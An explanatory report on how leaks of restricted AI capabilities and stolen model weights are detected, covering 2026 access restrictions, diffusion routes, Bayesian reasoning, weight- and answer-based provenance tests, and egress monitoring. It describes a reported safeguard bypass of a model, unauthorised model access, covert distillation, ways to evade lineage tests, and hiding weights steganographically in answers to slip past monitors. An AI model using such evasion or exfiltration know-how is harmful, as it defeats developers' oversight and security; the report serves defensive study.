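# Signs that controlled AI capabilities are leaking: how they are detected and told apart from ordinary progress

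## What is being contained, how it can get out, and what counts as a sign

A controlled AI capability is something an AI model can do that its developer, or a government, reserves for approved users. The practice became prominent in 2026, when two American developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, began restricting their strongest cyber tools to organisations they had vetted, because models had become so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A containment regime is the set of rules and technical measures that keep a capability with its approved users.

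Such a regime can fail without anyone announcing it. Often, outsiders can observe only that another developer's new model can suddenly do what few models could do before. Ordinary competition produces the same observation, so detecting a leak is mostly a matter of distinguishing it from ordinary competition.

A model's weights are the numbers adjusted during its training. RAND (2024), a US policy research organisation, treats them as the part of an AI system most worth guarding, because they encode what the model can do, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights secret, and users reach the model only through a provider, the company that runs it and sees the traffic to it. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and RAND notes that there is then no point in guarding any particular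 copy.

### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it gave access to a consortium of technology companies through Project Glasswing, a step that InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) described as unusual. The software developer Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported Anthropic's explanation that the model, though general-purpose, was so strong at security research that the software industry needed time to prepare. Anthropic later extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

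The next restriction came from the US government. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards. These include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests for potentially harmful security work. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

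According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government imposed the controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) also attributed the order to fears that users could circumvent the guardrails. The government cleared Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that, by Anthropic's count, blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

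Anthropic also gave the same tasks to weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, all found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is right, the Amazon researchers got past the safeguards without obtaining anything they could not have had elsewhere. Containment can fail in this way without an exclusive capability escaping.

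OpenAI's main case is GPT-6 Astra, which its *Path to Astra* (2026) rated "Critical" in cybersecurity, a level the company had given to no earlier model. A model reaches that level if, without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severities in many well-defended real-world systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI released Astra broadly on 3 September but reserved its advanced cyber capabilities for what Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) called a small group of testers. Members of Daybreak Blue, the defenders' tier of OpenAI's programme for security professionals, were to get access later.

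Figures for an earlier OpenAI family show how much tiers can differ. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that in the company's tests, the restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, responded to 95% of requests for advanced security work. The general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to 1.5%, and the version that Daybreak Blue members received responded to 2%.

These arrangements were still in place in November 2026. On 9 November, Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all users and offered Mythos 5.2, again the same underlying model, to organisations that apply through a verification programme, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November for a limited number of customers in Daybreak Red, its tier for offensive testing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*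 relayed complaints from some in the security trade that the limits on Daybreak Blue handicap defenders against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic also limited the new model's gains in some skills that could speed up AI development itself, such as improving the design of language models. This differs from restricting access because a skill that training never produced cannot leak.

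### Five routes by which a capability spreads

Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more holders by any route, lawful or not. Some of it is deliberate, as when Anthropic enlarged Glasswing. The rest happens in five main ways.

Exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of a model's weights out of the systems that hold them, gives a thief more than any other route. RAND cited reported training costs of 78 million dollars for GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models from 2023, compared with an estimated half a cent or less to generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. RAND lists two prerequisites for using stolen weights, computing power and the model's architecture, which is the structure that the weights fill. A thief might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. A stolen copy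 runs without the provider's classifiers and monitoring, so nobody keeps a record of its use like the 30 days of customer data that Anthropic keeps by default for safety monitoring of Mythos.

Distillation can copy a model's capabilities without taking its weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, and so needs only a large number of the teacher's answers. Companies routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to outsiders covertly distilling Claude, which it says happens on an industrial scale and can reproduce Claude's capabilities without the safeguards. Help Net Security reported Anthropic's claim that its newer defences cut the data these distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but outsiders can't check that figure without the traffic records. The White House made the best-known accusation of this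 kind, which remains in dispute, when it said that Moonshot AI had distilled Fable to build its Kimi K3 model.

A third route is access by people who should not have it. They may borrow an approved customer's account, buy access from a reseller or use prompts that get past the model's safeguards. The restrictions on Mythos Preview seem to have failed in this way. According to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model on the day Anthropic announced it. Fortune (2026) added that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor, and that the group still had access when Bloomberg's report came out two weeks later. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. People with such access can use the capability but do not possess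 it, so the provider can cut them off once it notices. But if they save enough of the outputs, they can use them for distillation.

Employees also take knowledge with them when they leave. RAND chose to concentrate on weights partly because the alternatives are so hard to protect. An architecture, for example, is a small piece of information that can leave "in the mind of an engineer", and many more employees need to know it. An engineer who changes employers may save the new employer months of failed experiments, even without taking a model. The law treats some of this as theft of trade secrets, but much of it as a normal part of changing jobs.

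Last, another developer can reach the same capability independently. It has its own chips, data and researchers, reads the same published papers, and may be only a few months behind. Anthropic predicted in its April announcement of Project Glasswing, which Willison quoted, that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would spread before long, given the rate of AI progress. Independent rediscovery is the only one of the five in which the containment regime has not failed. It may still defeat the regime's purpose, because a browser flaw is just as dangerous when an independently developed model finds it.

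From outside, all five can end the same way, with a developer that had no strong model now having one that scores well. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do, not how it gained the ability.

### Weighing an observation

The usual way to reason from an ambiguous observation is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in terms of odds. Write *E* for the observation:

$$\frac{P(\text{leak}\mid E)}{P(\text{no leak}\mid E)}=\frac{P(\text{leak})}{P(\text{no leak})}\times\frac{P(E\mid \text{leak})}{P(E\mid \text{no leak})}$$

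The odds of a leak after an observation (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if there was a leak, divided by its probability if there wasn't. An observation counts as an indicator of a leak if this ratio is above one, and the higher the ratio, the better the indicator.

A hypothetical example shows the size of the effect. Suppose that 10% of strong open-weight releases depend on a leak, and that a capability jump (a rise in measured capability larger than the earlier trend predicts) appears in 50% of those releases and 10% of the others. Among a thousand releases, the counts would be as follows.

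| Invented example | Jump | No jump | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rests on a leak | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| No leak | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The prior odds of a leak are 1 to 9, and the likelihood ratio is 50% divided by 10%, or 5. The posterior odds are therefore 5 to 9, a probability of about 36%. This matches the table, where 50 of the 140 releases with a jump are based on a leak. Although a jump is five times as common among leak-based releases, an honest explanation is still more probable because there are nine times as many honest releases.

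Most disagreement over a real case concerns the two numbers that are hardest to know, the prior probability of theft and how often honest developers' releases show a jump. With a prior of 1% instead of 10%, the same jump raises the probability of theft only to about 5%; with a prior of 30%, the probability rises to 68%. Two analysts can therefore agree on how strongly a jump points to theft and still disagree about whether a theft took place. Honest developers produce jumps when they find a better training method, buy a large batch of chips, or skip a release so that two steps of progress arrive together. These jumps are more common in years of fast progress, so a jump is weaker evidence of theft in those years. If 25% of honest releases showed a jump, the likelihood ratio would fall to 2 and the posterior probability, with a 10% prior, to 18%.

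The Fable 5 episode gives an example of an indicator with almost no value. By Anthropic's own testing, a range of models could find the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so an unfamiliar model's ability to find them would be almost no evidence that its developer had taken anything from Anthropic. A useful indicator has to be something that a developer working independently would seldom produce.

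How rarely a sign must appear without a leak depends on how sure one needs to be. Raising the invented prior of 10% to 95% requires an observation with a likelihood ratio of 171. Hardly any benchmark result could have a ratio that high. A mark that the original developer planted in its model might, because an unrelated model would almost never show it.

### Indicators that share a cause

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of several modest indicators can be misleading. If the new release in the invented example shows a jump on a coding test and another on a mathematics test, each with a likelihood ratio of 5, multiplying them gives 25 and raises the estimated probability of a leak from 10% to 74%.

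That calculation is valid only if, within each group of releases, a jump on one test makes a jump on the other no more likely. This is hardly ever true. A generally better model does better at coding and at mathematics, whatever made it better. The correct second factor is the ratio for the mathematics jump among releases that have already jumped on coding:

$$\frac{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{leak})}{P(E_1,E_2\mid \text{no leak})}=\frac{P(E_1\mid \text{leak})}{P(E_1\mid \text{no leak})}\times\frac{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{leak})}{P(E_2\mid E_1,\text{no leak})}$$

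Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the mathematics jump accompanies the coding jump in 90% of the leak-based releases and 80% of the honest ones. The second factor is then 1.125, which raises the probability only from 36% to 38%. Ten more benchmarks of the same sort would hardly help, but one observation of a different kind, such as a burst of suspicious traffic in the provider's records some months before the release, could change the probability a great deal.

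News reports need the same caution. Arab News, Fortune and SiliconANGLE (2026) all reported that a forum group got into Mythos Preview, but all three drew on Bloomberg's account, so they amount to one confirmation. The evidence behind Bloomberg's report, which SiliconANGLE described as screenshots and a live demonstration, does make the story more credible.

### Why silence is weak evidence

In the invented table, the absence of a jump lowers the probability of a leak from 10% to about 6%. That reduction applies only to released models. If a thief steals the weights and runs them privately, there is no release or benchmark score to check, so the table doesn't cover that case.

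There are decent reasons to expect a capable thief to keep a stolen model secret. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a blog post he describes as hastily written, Banerjee argues that a state would earn little by selling public access to a stolen model, since it could not match the original company on price. It would gain more by stealing a model that the developer uses internally and has not yet released, then using it to speed up its own AI research. Publishing the model would give up much of this advantage. It would also do diplomatic damage, and the victim could recognise its own model, for instance by training in a hidden response to a secret passphrase and then trying the passphrase on the suspect model. The victim would also tighten its security, so the thief might not get a second chance. Banerjee can imagine activists posting stolen weights on principle but thinks states are unlikely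 to do so. If he is right, the leaks that become public are a skewed sample that leaves out the most capable thieves.

This argument is about incentives and has no documented case behind it. Banerjee himself notes, on the other side, that if open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a couple of months, stolen weights are worth less and fewer people will bother to steal them. How often silent theft happens is unknown, but the forum group shows that quiet use is possible. Its members reportedly used Mythos Preview regularly for two weeks, though not for security work, and this became public because a person familiar with the matter talked to Bloomberg. Outside measurements of anybody's capabilities would not have revealed it.

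A year without a suspicious release is also weak evidence that no theft has happened. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone has stolen a particular model, and that one thief in twenty ever publishes the result (another invented figure). The chance of seeing no suspicious release that year is then 95% if the model was stolen and at most 100% if it was not, so seeing none lowers the probability of theft only from 10% to 9.5%. The developer's own network is a better place to look for thefts of this sort. RAND pointed out that the weights of leading models run to terabytes, which makes an unauthorised copy easier to detect as it leaves.

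## Leaked weights: LLaMA, Miqu and tests of a model's ancestry

The two best-known leaks of model weights were discovered because somebody posted the files online. It was obvious who had made LLaMA, but users had to guess Miqu's maker from how the model behaved.

### Two leaks in public

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers who applied for access under a non-commercial licence. On 3 March a user of the web forum 4chan posted a link for downloading them over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which people who download a file also pass it on. Forum users and hobbyists were therefore the first to notice the leak. Less than a week later, a researcher who had both the leaked files and Meta's official ones told The Verge that they matched. Meta said only that some people had tried to get around its approval process.

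Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but nobody could reverse the spread because BitTorrent has no central host that could delete the files. Within days of the leak, hobbyists were running the smallest model on laptops. In July, Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download.

Miqu was harder to trace. Around 28 January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded it to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, without naming its maker. Users suspected that it came from Mistral AI, a French developer, because it did unusually well on informal tests, used the same prompt format as Mistral's models, and gave answers resembling those of Mistral Medium, which the company offered only through its own service. On 31 January Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this on X. He said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked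 copy of an old model. Quantisation stores weights with fewer digits to save memory, and a watermark is a mark that a developer plants in a model to recognise it later. Mensch did not explain in his post how the watermark worked or whether it had helped to identify the customer. He did not demand the files' removal, and users were soon publishing modified versions.

The users had guessed right, but their evidence could not prove it, because an open-weight model trained on Mistral Medium's answers would also have resembled Mistral Medium. That would have been distillation, with no theft of weights. Only Mistral could compare the upload's weights with the original's. Outsiders could have compared them with Llama 2's and would probably have found a match, because Mensch said that Mistral had made the old model by training Llama 2 further. That match would have been little evidence of a leak,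 since many lawful models descend from Llama 2.

### Comparing two sets of weights

The LLaMA files were easy to identify because nobody had altered them. Identical files have the same cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, but changing a single weight changes the hash. A lineage test, which checks statistically whether one model's weights descend from another's, has to work on altered copies.

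Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, describe a test that uses nothing but the two sets of weights. It applies to models built from residual blocks, as nearly all current language models are. Such a model represents each token as a list of *d* numbers and passes the list through a stack of blocks, each of which computes a correction and adds it to the list. In the part of the block that matters here, a matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ spreads the list over a layer of hidden units, and a matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ turns the result back into *d* numbers. The test multiplies the two matrices and splits the product:

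$$M = W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(M)}{d}\,I + E$$

*I* is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and tr(*M*) is the sum of the diagonal entries of *M*. The first term measures how much the block simply scales its input. Training produces this term in every model of this design, related or not, so it cannot help establish ancestry. The remainder *E* differs from one training run to the next but largely survives later modifications.

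To compare models A and B, an algorithm pairs their blocks so that the total similarity of the remainders is as high as possible. The score is the average similarity over the *N* pairs, where π(*ℓ*) is the block of B paired with block *ℓ* of A:

$$\text{score}(A,B)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\cos\!\left(E^{A}_{\ell},\,E^{B}_{\pi(\ell)}\right)$$

A score near 1 means the remainders are almost the same, and a score near 0 means they have nothing in common. The two models count as related if their score is higher than A's score against any model known to be independent of it.

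Thakur and Khoury tried this on small language models of about 30 million parameters (individual weights). They made altered copies of these models and also trained independent models and distilled students.

| Relation to the original | Mean score | Extreme score |
|---|---|---|
| Quantised to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 | lowest 0.999 |
| Fine-tuned through a small add-on, then merged | 0.998 | lowest 0.996 |
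| Fine-tuned (trained further) | 0.980 | lowest 0.980 |
| Pruned (30–70% of weights set to zero) | 0.937 | lowest 0.855 |
| Distilled student | 0.002 | highest below 0.005 |
| Independent model | 0.003 | highest below 0.005 |

Every descendant scored higher than every unrelated model, which gives an AUC of 1. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated one, so guessing would give 0.5. In a separate experiment on very small networks, the score rose and fell with the share of its weights that a blended model inherited from each parent.

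The result held up on real models with about seven billion parameters. Against Llama 2, its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, a fine-tune, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta had trained much further on program code, scored only 0.336. Seven independent models of the same architecture scored close to zero. The paper's text gives all seven scores as below 0.00005, but its table lists one as 0.0004, which is still over 800 times smaller than CodeLlama's. A model with Miqu's history would probably score like CodeLlama against Llama 2, and more like the chat version against Mistral's original.

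A thief can easily disguise a model by shuffling its hidden units, which reorders the weights without changing what the model computes. The test still works because the shuffle cancels out in the product $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$, leaving the score unchanged. A direct comparison of weights lost about 95% of its signal after shuffling, when tried on fine-tuned versions of four public model families.

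Thakur and Khoury also attacked their own test by adjusting the weights of a small network to lower the score while keeping its performance. Lowering the score to the level of an unrelated model increased the network's error by only 1.5%, while pushing it reliably below that level increased the error by 12%. If large models behave the same way, which nobody has shown, a thief who knows the test could evade it with a tolerable loss of performance.

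An AUC of 1 on a few dozen pairs also doesn't establish a very low rate of false accusations. With *n* independent models for comparison, the p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models are unrelated) can't be smaller than 1/(*n*+1). Llama 2 has seven comparison models, so its minimum is 1/8. The gap between the scores is so wide that the true error rate is presumably far lower, but demonstrating this would take many more independently trained models of exactly the same shape, and these are scarce. The two models being tested must also have the same number of blocks and the same *d*. The score is the same in both directions, so it can't be used to determine which model came first.

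### Testing for memory of the training order

When a company runs a suspect model behind its own service, outsiders have no weights to compare. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found a signal that they could measure by querying the model. A palimpsest is a reused parchment on which traces of the earlier writing remain. Training text similarly leaves traces in a language model, and text from late in training leaves stronger ones. A model that descends from another should therefore predict the later part of its parent's training text slightly better than the earlier part.

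The test needs a record of the order in which the parent was trained on its examples. Developers normally shuffle their data before training, so this order is random. The null hypothesis is that the suspect is independent of the parent's training run. If that is true, the suspect's familiarity with an example cannot depend on the example's position in the parent's training order, even if the suspect's developer used exactly the same data in another order.

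The tester first draws a random sample of examples $x_i$ with their positions $t_i$ in the training order, and then obtains the probability that the suspect assigns to each. Some texts are easier to predict than others for any model, so the tester divides by the probability from a reference model known to be independent. The test statistic is Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which measures how well the ranking by one quantity agrees with the ranking by another:

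$$\phi=\rho\!\left(\left\{\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{reference}}(x_i)}\right\},\;\{t_i\}\right)$$

Under the null hypothesis, this correlation is close to zero and has a known distribution, so the tester can calculate a p-value. The actual correlations are typically between 0.001 and 0.1, and detecting them requires a large sample. For a small correlation, the signal in standard deviations is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of examples. A correlation of 0.006 over 10,000 examples gives 0.6 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from chance. Over a million examples, it gives 6 standard deviations, which would occur by chance about once in a billion tests.

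Kuditipudi and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose developers had published the training data in order. They tested more than 40 models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, that other people had fine-tuned from these, and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower for all but six. Three of those six had lost much of their parent model's ability to predict ordinary text. Several models unrelated to Pythia all had p-values above 0.1, as expected. The test also revealed a labelling error, because one Pythia model matched the training order of a different data set from the one in its documentation, with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰.

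Testers could still detect the order of the data in an OLMo model's first training pass after the model had trained on another 544 billion tokens, although they needed 64 million tokens of queries. The makers of some fine-tuned models in the experiments had averaged the weights of several versions, a simple kind of merging. The experiments did not cover pruning or quantisation.

If a commercial service returns text without probabilities, as many do, the tester can give the model the beginning of an example and check whether it produces the right next token. Doing this once for each of three million examples gave a p-value of about 0.0002 on OLMo, which is much weaker than the result of a test with real probabilities but still informative. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that a typical test would cost about $180 at OpenAI's May 2025 prices for a small model.

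Two other methods test for the signal in text the suspect model has already written, so they don't require querying it. One needed several hundred thousand tokens. The other needed only a few hundred, but the parent's developer had to retrain the last part of the model on reshuffled data. In small-scale tests, this second method could no longer reliably detect the signal once the suspect's maker had fine-tuned it on 1% as many documents as the parent was trained on.

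A p-value of 10⁻⁸ is far stronger evidence than the previous section's likelihood ratio of 171, which would raise a 10% suspicion to 95%. At this level, an error is more likely to come from a wrong record of the training order or a reference model that was not independent than from chance.

### Comparing answers instead

Other methods compare two models' answers and do not need the training order. Earlier tests of models that sort inputs into fixed categories used the fact that a derived model often sorts borderline inputs the same way as its original. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) adapts this idea to language models by using multiple-choice questions, which also have a fixed set of answers. From 3,000 questions, it selects 40 that the parent model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The parent must choose the same wrong option even when the options are reordered, it must clearly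 prefer that option to the others, and an unrelated model must rarely choose it. The tester then asks the suspect model each of the 40 questions with the options in four different orders and counts how often it makes the parent's mistake.

In one example, a fine-tuned version of one of the Chinese developer Alibaba's Qwen models agreed with its parent on 39 of the 40 selected questions, while an unrelated Qwen model agreed on 10. On 40 random questions the gap was smaller, 32 to 21, because competent models often agree on the right answer.

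In tests on 770 pairs of public models, Zhang and colleagues' method, Stemma, detected 87.8% of the related pairs at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the unrelated ones. The related models included fine-tuned, merged and quantised versions but no pruned ones. Changing the instructions and settings under which a model ran did little to reduce detection. Four older methods detected at most 19.4% of the same related pairs, mainly because they were sensitive to the difference between plain and chat-style prompts. When every model received plain prompts, the best older method detected 81.6% and Stemma 89.8%.

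These figures give a likelihood ratio of about 88. A positive result would raise a suspicion from 10% to 91%, still short of 95%, but from 1% to only 47%. Someone who screens every new release without a particular reason for suspicion should therefore expect about as many false alarms as real finds. The calculation assumes that the suspect model's developer is not trying to evade the test. Zhang and colleagues did not test evasion, and they warn that a developer who knew the public question set could alter the model's answers to it.

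A more basic problem with comparing answers is that models can resemble each other because they learned from the same data. Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026), in *TokenPrint*, gave 32 open-weight models the beginnings of 250 sentences, mostly statements of fact, and compared the 20 most likely continuations in each pair of models. Models that shared training data but no weights had an average overlap of 0.48, while models fine-tuned from a common base had an average overlap with that base of only 0.39. After a correction for shared vocabulary, the figures were 0.35 and 0.33. Both averages rest on just three pairs, but the shared-data effect reappeared in models that other organisations had trained on the same text. A high overlap is therefore evidence of some common history, but that history may only be training on the same public data set.

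Within a family, the method could narrow the search to close relatives but rarely identified the parent. Wu and colleagues tested five small models that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on the answers of its own R1 model. Among 33 candidates, the method ranked the documented parent first for one model and second for the other four, behind a close relative each time.

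A model quantised to 8 bits per weight had an overlap of 0.92 with its original. At 4 bits the overlap fell to between 0.82 and 0.85, barely above the 0.81 for the most similar pair of different models. Heavy compression of the kind hobbyists use to run large models at home can therefore reduce the overlap about as much as light fine-tuning does.

### Many possible parents

A suspicious release often has dozens of possible parents, and testing more of them raises the chance of a false match. If each comparison has a 1% chance of a false match and the errors are independent, 50 comparisons have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. A model may also have more than one true ancestor, because developers fine-tune models that are themselves fine-tunes and merge models from different sources.

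*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that tests all the candidates together. It measures how far each candidate's answers are from the suspect's, then tests whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain if all were equally distant. If so, it adds that candidate to a list of probable ancestors and repeats the test on the rest, stopping when no remaining candidate stands out. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the list contained both ancestors 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models. All 455 models in the benchmark were small, with at most 3 billion parameters.

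The mathematical guarantee is that, with enough prompts, the list will include every true ancestor in at least 95% of cases. It does not similarly limit the probability of listing a model that is not an ancestor. A candidate could stand out merely because it shared training data with the suspect. One of the two distance measures that Qiu and colleagues use, agreement on the next token, comes from earlier work by Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, and Kuditipudi and colleagues had shown how the earlier method can fail. It gave a higher similarity score to two independently trained Pythia models with similar data (0.80) than to one of them and its own fine-tune (0.77). The list is best used to choose candidates for a stricter test.

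### A negative result does not rule out distillation

Thakur and Khoury designed their test to score distilled students near zero. They count a student trained from scratch as unrelated to its teacher, even if it imitates the teacher perfectly. In their experiment, distillation raised the student's rate of agreement with its teacher by 1.4 percentage points but had no detectable effect on the ancestry score. A negative result from such a test is therefore evidence against copied weights, but it doesn't show whether a developer trained its model on answers from someone else's model.

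The tests on answers do not fill this gap. Zhang and colleagues list distilled models among their successes, but these are existing models fine-tuned on a teacher's text, and Stemma identifies the existing model as the parent, not the teacher. Wu and colleagues compared 13 models with a large DeepSeek model and found that R1's students did not stand out as a group (p = 0.13). Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test students trained from scratch. Finding a teacher requires other evidence, such as its typical wording in the student's text.

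A thief could use the gap deliberately by running a stolen model privately, collecting its answers and training a new model of a different shape on them. A comparison of weights would not link the new model to the stolen one, and the victim's traffic records would contain no suspicious queries because the thief had never used the victim's service. This route is more expensive than publishing the stolen copy, but it removes the two traces an investigator would look for first.

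### Who can run a test when the parent is secret

Researchers developed all these methods through experiments on public models. In the cases that matter most for containment, the suspected parent is a closed model, and the tests differ in how much access to it they need.

| Test | Needed from the parent | Needed from the suspect |
|---|---|---|
| Thakur and Khoury | Weights | Weights, in a model of the same shape |
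| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of at least part of the training data | Probabilities of given texts, or many short answers |
| Zhang and colleagues | Probabilities of the next token | Text answers |
| Wu and colleagues | Most likely next tokens | Most likely next tokens |
| Qiu and colleagues | Answers to a set of prompts | Answers to the same prompts |

The parent's developer has everything in the middle column and can run any of the tests on an open-weight suspect, though comparing weights requires the two models' shapes to match. Outsiders can compare the weights only if the developer shows them to a trusted party, such as a government laboratory. With access to the closed model's service, they could compare answers, but shared training data can make that comparison misleading. If the developer has never released the model, outsiders have neither weights nor answers to compare.

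The developer would therefore usually make the accusation, hold the evidence and be the only one able to check it. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest disclosing part of the training order, such as the order of the Wikipedia articles, so that a third party can repeat the test without seeing the rest of the data. With Stemma, the developer could give the third party the 40 questions and the expected mistakes.

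With partial disclosure, a dishonest accuser could fabricate the evidence. The accuser could sort the Wikipedia articles by how familiar they are to the suspect model and present this as its own model's training order, or choose 40 questions on which the two models happen to make the same mistakes. To rule this out, a developer can deposit the record, or a hash of it, with a third party before the suspect model appears. This would cost almost nothing and reveal nothing until the developer needed to use it.

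## Detecting theft and unauthorised access at the source

An ancestry test needs a suspect model to examine, so it can't detect a thief who runs stolen weights in private. But the weights must first leave the developer's systems, and the developer can monitor for that.

### Attackers and security levels

For its 2024 report on protecting model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior or security staff at leading AI companies and six government security specialists. It sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill, and described the categories as points on a continuum. It also defined five security levels for the systems that hold weights. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) summarises each level by the attackers it should stop.

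| Level | What the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the very best of those institutions |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that it protected the model's weights with more than 100 security controls. For example, two people must approve access to the weights, and staff computers run only approved programs. Anthropic designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated non-state attackers, which is closer to SL3 than to SL4 on RAND's scale. The statement came almost a year before Mythos Preview, so it doesn't establish how Anthropic protects its 2026 models. Keri Warr of Anthropic co-wrote the study by Rinberg and colleagues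 and an October 2026 follow-up, but both tested their defences on open-weight models, so they aren't evidence that Anthropic uses those defences on Claude.

### Limiting what can leave

Anthropic takes advantage of the size of model weights by limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Its security systems can block the traffic if an unusual volume suggests a theft. If the average answer is 2 kilobytes, as Rinberg and colleagues assume, one terabyte of weights is as large as 500 million answers. There are few innocent reasons for a server that normally sends text to send that much extra data, so seeing it is strong evidence of theft. The obvious innocent reason is an authorised copy, such as a backup, and the developer can check its own records for one.

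Anthropic called its limits preliminary. It expected to tighten them until copying the weights unnoticed would be very difficult, even for a thief who had broken into much of the rest of its systems.

No provider can reduce the limit to zero. RAND noted that customers expect to reach a model online at any time, which restricts how far its developer can isolate it. A provider's data centres may send out hundreds of gigabytes a day in normal operation. An attacker who controlled the server running the model could try to hide pieces of the weights in its answers, a practice called steganography. The volume of traffic would look normal, because the server would have sent those answers anyway. A simple filter can catch an answer full of strange digits, but not one that reads like ordinary prose.

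### Recomputing a sample of the answers

Rinberg and colleagues' defence relies on the fact that an honest server has very little freedom in what it writes. To produce each token, a language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A sampling program then picks one with some randomness, which it derives from a starting number called a seed. In the most common open-source serving software, the rule is:

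$$Y^*=\arg\max_i\left(\frac{l_i}{T}+g_i\right)$$

Here $l_i$ is the model's score for token *i*, *T* is a setting that controls how much the randomness matters, and $g_i$ is a random number computed from the seed. The server picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the same model, preceding text and seed can therefore work out which token the server should have sent. A thief who cannot choose the seed has to send a different token, at least occasionally, to convey a hidden message.

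The defence has three stages. First, a gateway between the model and its users records every input and answer, along with the seed and the model version. Second, a separate trusted machine checks a random sample of these records. It runs each recorded answer through the model in one pass and works out which token the model should have produced at each position, given the preceding text that the server actually sent. If it generated the answer afresh, a single different token could make the rest of the two texts diverge, so they could no longer be usefully compared. Checking the recorded answer is also several times more efficient than generating a new one. Third, security staff investigate any large discrepancies.

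Small discrepancies are normal because computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on how many users a server is handling. When two tokens have almost the same score, the difference can change which one the model outputs. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed and mapped where the answers diverged. About 95% of the points on the map had only one continuation. When they repeated this with a Llama model on their own machine, the figure was 99.8%.

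The trusted machine therefore has to estimate whether rounding could explain each mismatch. If Δ is the gap between the totals of the prescribed token and the token actually sent, and the noise in each total follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, then the probability that noise reversed their order is:

$$P=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ set to 1, a gap of zero gives a probability of 50% and a gap of 3 gives less than 2%. The real calculation compares the token with many rivals at once, on the same principle.

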